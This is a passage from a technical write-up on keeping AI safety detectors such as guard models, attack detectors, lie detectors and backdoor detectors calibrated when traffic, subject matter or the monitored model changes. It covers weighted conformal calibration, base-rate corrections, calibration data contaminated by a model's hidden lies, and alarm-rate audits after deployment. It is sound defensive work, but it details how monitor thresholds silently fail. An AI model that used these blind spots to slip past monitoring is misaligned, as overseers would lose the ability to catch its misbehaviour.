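where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new benign distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of cases. In the running example, if benign scores rise by 1 point, ε is 0.38. The limit is then 39%, while the actual FPR is 9%. The formula is more useful as a warning, since a distance of only 0.02 could triple the FPR from 1% to 3%.

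In their email test, a BERT-based detector had a false positive rate of 1.1% on legitimate email from one source when calibrated on email from that source, and 2.1% when calibrated on email from another. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests a related method for filtering false claims out of answers. When Llama-3.2-3B computed the scores, the method's guarantee often failed on all three datasets if the calibration data came from a different distribution. Some scoring methods that had looked robust with Qwen3-4B did worse with Llama, so robustness on one model is weak evidence of robustness on another.

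Weighted conformal calibration can correct for a known change in the inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score by how much more common that kind of input has become:

w(x) = probability of x in new traffic / probability of x in old traffic

Suppose that scores for ordinary benign prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0, and scores for harmless security questions with a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If security questions make up 10% of the calibration set, a threshold of 2.59 gives a 1% false positive rate (FPR). If they make up 30% of new benign traffic, the same threshold gives an FPR of 2.0%. Weighting each security question in the calibration set by 3 and each ordinary prompt by 0.78 raises the threshold to 2.90, which brings the FPR on the new traffic back to 1%.

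The developer must know or estimate these ratios, for example by training a classifier to tell old benign inputs from new ones. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that weighting also makes the result less stable, because a few heavily weighted cases have a large effect on it. By a common rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted calibration cases in this example are equivalent to only about 690 unweighted ones.

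More importantly, the method assumes that the same kind of input gets the same scores as before. It can correct for new prompts on an old model, but not for a new model that gives different scores to the same prompts.

### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

A detector whose output is supposed to be a probability needs a correction when the base rate changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are its likelihood ratio times the odds given by the base rate. If each class's scores keep the same distribution, only the base rate π changes, so

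new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)]

where the odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p). For example, a case with a probability of 0.9 on a benchmark that is half attacks has odds of 9. If one case in 1,000 is an attack in deployment, the new odds are 9/999 and the probability is 0.9%.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off of about 1% given earlier applies to the corrected probability. It is equivalent to a cut-off of 91% on the uncorrected probability. In the running example, both correspond to a score of 2.15, the threshold already found for these costs.

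The formula needs an estimate of the new base rate, which the alarm rate can supply in principle:

π = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With an alarm rate of 1.2%, an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 37%, π is 0.56%. But if the FPR is actually 1.2%, π is zero. For rare threats, this estimate is too sensitive to be useful unless the FPR is known very precisely. The correction also doesn't help if a new model shifts the scores.

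### With a few labelled pairs

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited detectors that check whether a described action breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The cases covered 20 domains, including data protection, finance and online platform policies. In each domain, they fitted a score and a threshold using activations from Llama-3.2-1B, then applied both to the other 19.

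Across these 380 ordered pairs, the average AUROC was 0.943, compared with 0.952 within a domain. The FPR was much less stable. A threshold set for a 5% FPR in one domain had a median FPR of 7% in another, and in one in twenty pairs the FPR was at least 26%. The subject model was the same throughout, so a change of subject matter alone was enough to make the threshold unreliable, even though the classifier still ranked examples almost as well.

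The researchers also reset the thresholds of guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content. Qwen3Guard ranked these cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but its built-in threshold caught few of the violations and gave an F1 of 0.158. For each domain, they used some labelled cases to choose a new threshold and others to test it, without changing the guard's weights. Average F1 across the 20 domains rose to 0.766 with ten labelled pairs, each with one compliant and one violating case, and to 0.804 with all the available calibration data. The paper's main comparison lists 0.804 as a ten-pair result, but its detailed results show that this figure is for the full data.

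These gains are smaller than they look, because half of the cases were violations and flagging everything would already give an F1 of 0.667. Two other guards were still below that baseline after the ten-pair reset, at 0.54 and 0.59. The reset can also make a good threshold worse. It lowered the F1 of a general language model acting as a judge from 0.831 to 0.748.

Ten benign cases are also far too few for a strict false-positive limit, so it is better to set the threshold on a larger benign set and use the labelled positives to check the TPR. A detector that catches 37% of positives has only a 1% chance of missing all ten, compared with almost 40% if its TPR has fallen to 9%. Missing all ten is therefore good evidence of a problem, although catching one or two does not rule it out.

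When the ranking has failed, the developer has to choose another score, as Bakker and Louizos did with their source probes, or refit the old one. Sadhu and colleagues' score is simple to refit. The developer subtracts the average activation for compliant cases from the average for violating ones, then measures how far a new activation lies in that direction. (The paper uses the opposite sign.) The score had AUROCs between 0.948 and 0.962 when refitted with ten pairs on each of nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, including fine-tuned versions.

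Besides the ten pairs, the researchers used other labelled cases to choose a layer and set the threshold. The task was also fairly easy, since a method that only counts words had an AUROC of 0.896. Deleting the rule from the text barely changed the refitted score's AUROC on any of the five models tested this way. The score seems to recognise scenarios that sound like violations, whether or not the stated rule forbids them. Neither a new threshold nor ten more pairs of the same kind would fix that.

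### What a new percentile can restore

The table shows what happens in the running example when a developer replaces the old 1% threshold of 2.33 with the 99th percentile of the new model's supposedly benign scores.

| New model | FPR and TPR at 2.33 | New threshold | FPR and TPR after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores 1 point higher | 9%, 75% | 3.33 | 1%, 37% |
| Only benign scores 1 point higher | 9%, 37% | 3.33 | 1%, 9% |
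| All scores 1 point higher, but 2% of the calibration cases are positives | 9%, 75% | 3.60 | 0.5%, 27% |

If all scores shift equally, the new percentile restores the original performance. If only the benign scores rise, the class means are 1 apart instead of 2. The new percentile restores the FPR, but the detector misses 91% of positives, and returning to a TPR of 37% would raise the FPR to 9%. A developer with only benign data can't tell these two cases apart, because the benign scores and the new threshold are the same in both.

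Hidden positives in the calibration set push the threshold up. This is a particular risk when the new model may misbehave. A developer might calibrate a lie detector on the model's answers to ordinary questions without noticing that 2% of them are lies. If the scores had not shifted, recalibrating on this set would lower the TPR from 37% to 27%, so keeping the old threshold would have been better. If 5% were lies, the TPR would be 17%. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor detector is less vulnerable to this, because a backdoored model behaves normally on calibration images without the trigger.

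Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that contamination lowers the FPR whenever the hidden positives exceed the threshold at a rate above the budget α. If their rate is below α, the FPR can rise slightly. With 2% contamination and a 1% budget, the FPR would rise only to about 1.02% even if every hidden positive scored below the threshold.

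In their tests on six image datasets with a 1% budget, clean calibration data would have increased detections by 17% when the contamination rate was 1%, and by 96% when it was 5%. They compared three remedies:

- Deleting the highest scores, in proportion to the contamination rate, raised the FPR to between 1.7% and 3.6%, because it also removed benign cases with high scores. In the running example with 2% contamination, it would give an FPR of 2.1%.
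- Labelling 50 random cases and calibrating only on the clean ones caught nothing, because 50 cases cannot support a 1% budget.
- Labelling the 50 highest-scoring cases and removing only the true positives recovered most of the lost detections, with an FPR of at most about 1%.

Labelling the highest-scoring examples is clearly the best of these methods if someone can label them reliably, which is the hard part for a lie detector.

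### After deployment

The alarm rate is the easiest metric to monitor because it needs no labels. In the running example, 100,000 cases a day with 100 positives produce about 1,036 alarms, and chance alone would rarely move this number by more than 100. A rise of 0.05 in all scores would add about 140 alarms, which is noticeable within a day. In practice, alarms tend to cluster, for instance when one user sends many similar requests, so developers should base the limits for the daily count on its past variation.

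The alarm rate can't distinguish a shift in benign scores from a wave of attacks, and it is nearly blind to misses. If the TPR fell from 37% to 9% while benign scores stayed the same, the daily count would drop by only 28. Reviewers therefore need to audit samples of cases too:

- A random sample of alarms shows what share are correct.
- A sample of cases just below the threshold can reveal misses. Among 1,000 random cases without an alarm there would be fewer than one missed positive on average, but among 1,000 cases with scores between 1.33 and 2.33 there would be four or five.
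- Known attacks, run through the new model at regular intervals, measure the TPR directly, though only for those attacks.

Audited cases can go into the next calibration set, but Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed benign cases are not a random sample. If a developer recalibrates only on cases that raised no alarm, the highest benign scores are missing, so the new threshold is too low. In the running example, the FPR would rise from 1% to 2% after one such recalibration and to 3% after a second. A random sample of all traffic, chosen before anyone looks at the alarms, avoids this problem.

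Bista and colleagues recommend recalibrating after any change to the scoring model or its prompt, even without a warning sign. This means freezing the new detector, collecting fresh benign cases, scoring them and setting the threshold before deployment. Until there are enough new cases, they recommend that people review everything. A detector that reads the subject model's activations or answers should also be recalibrated when that model is updated.

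*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of how language models call external tools, found that frozen thresholds exceeded their error budget by more as the distance between old and new data grew. For gradual changes, it proposes estimating this distance from rescored logs and recalibrating when it approaches the level at which the frozen threshold exceeds its budget. To find that level, a developer needs past shifts with known realised error rates, so a new deployment may have to start with a fixed schedule of audits instead.
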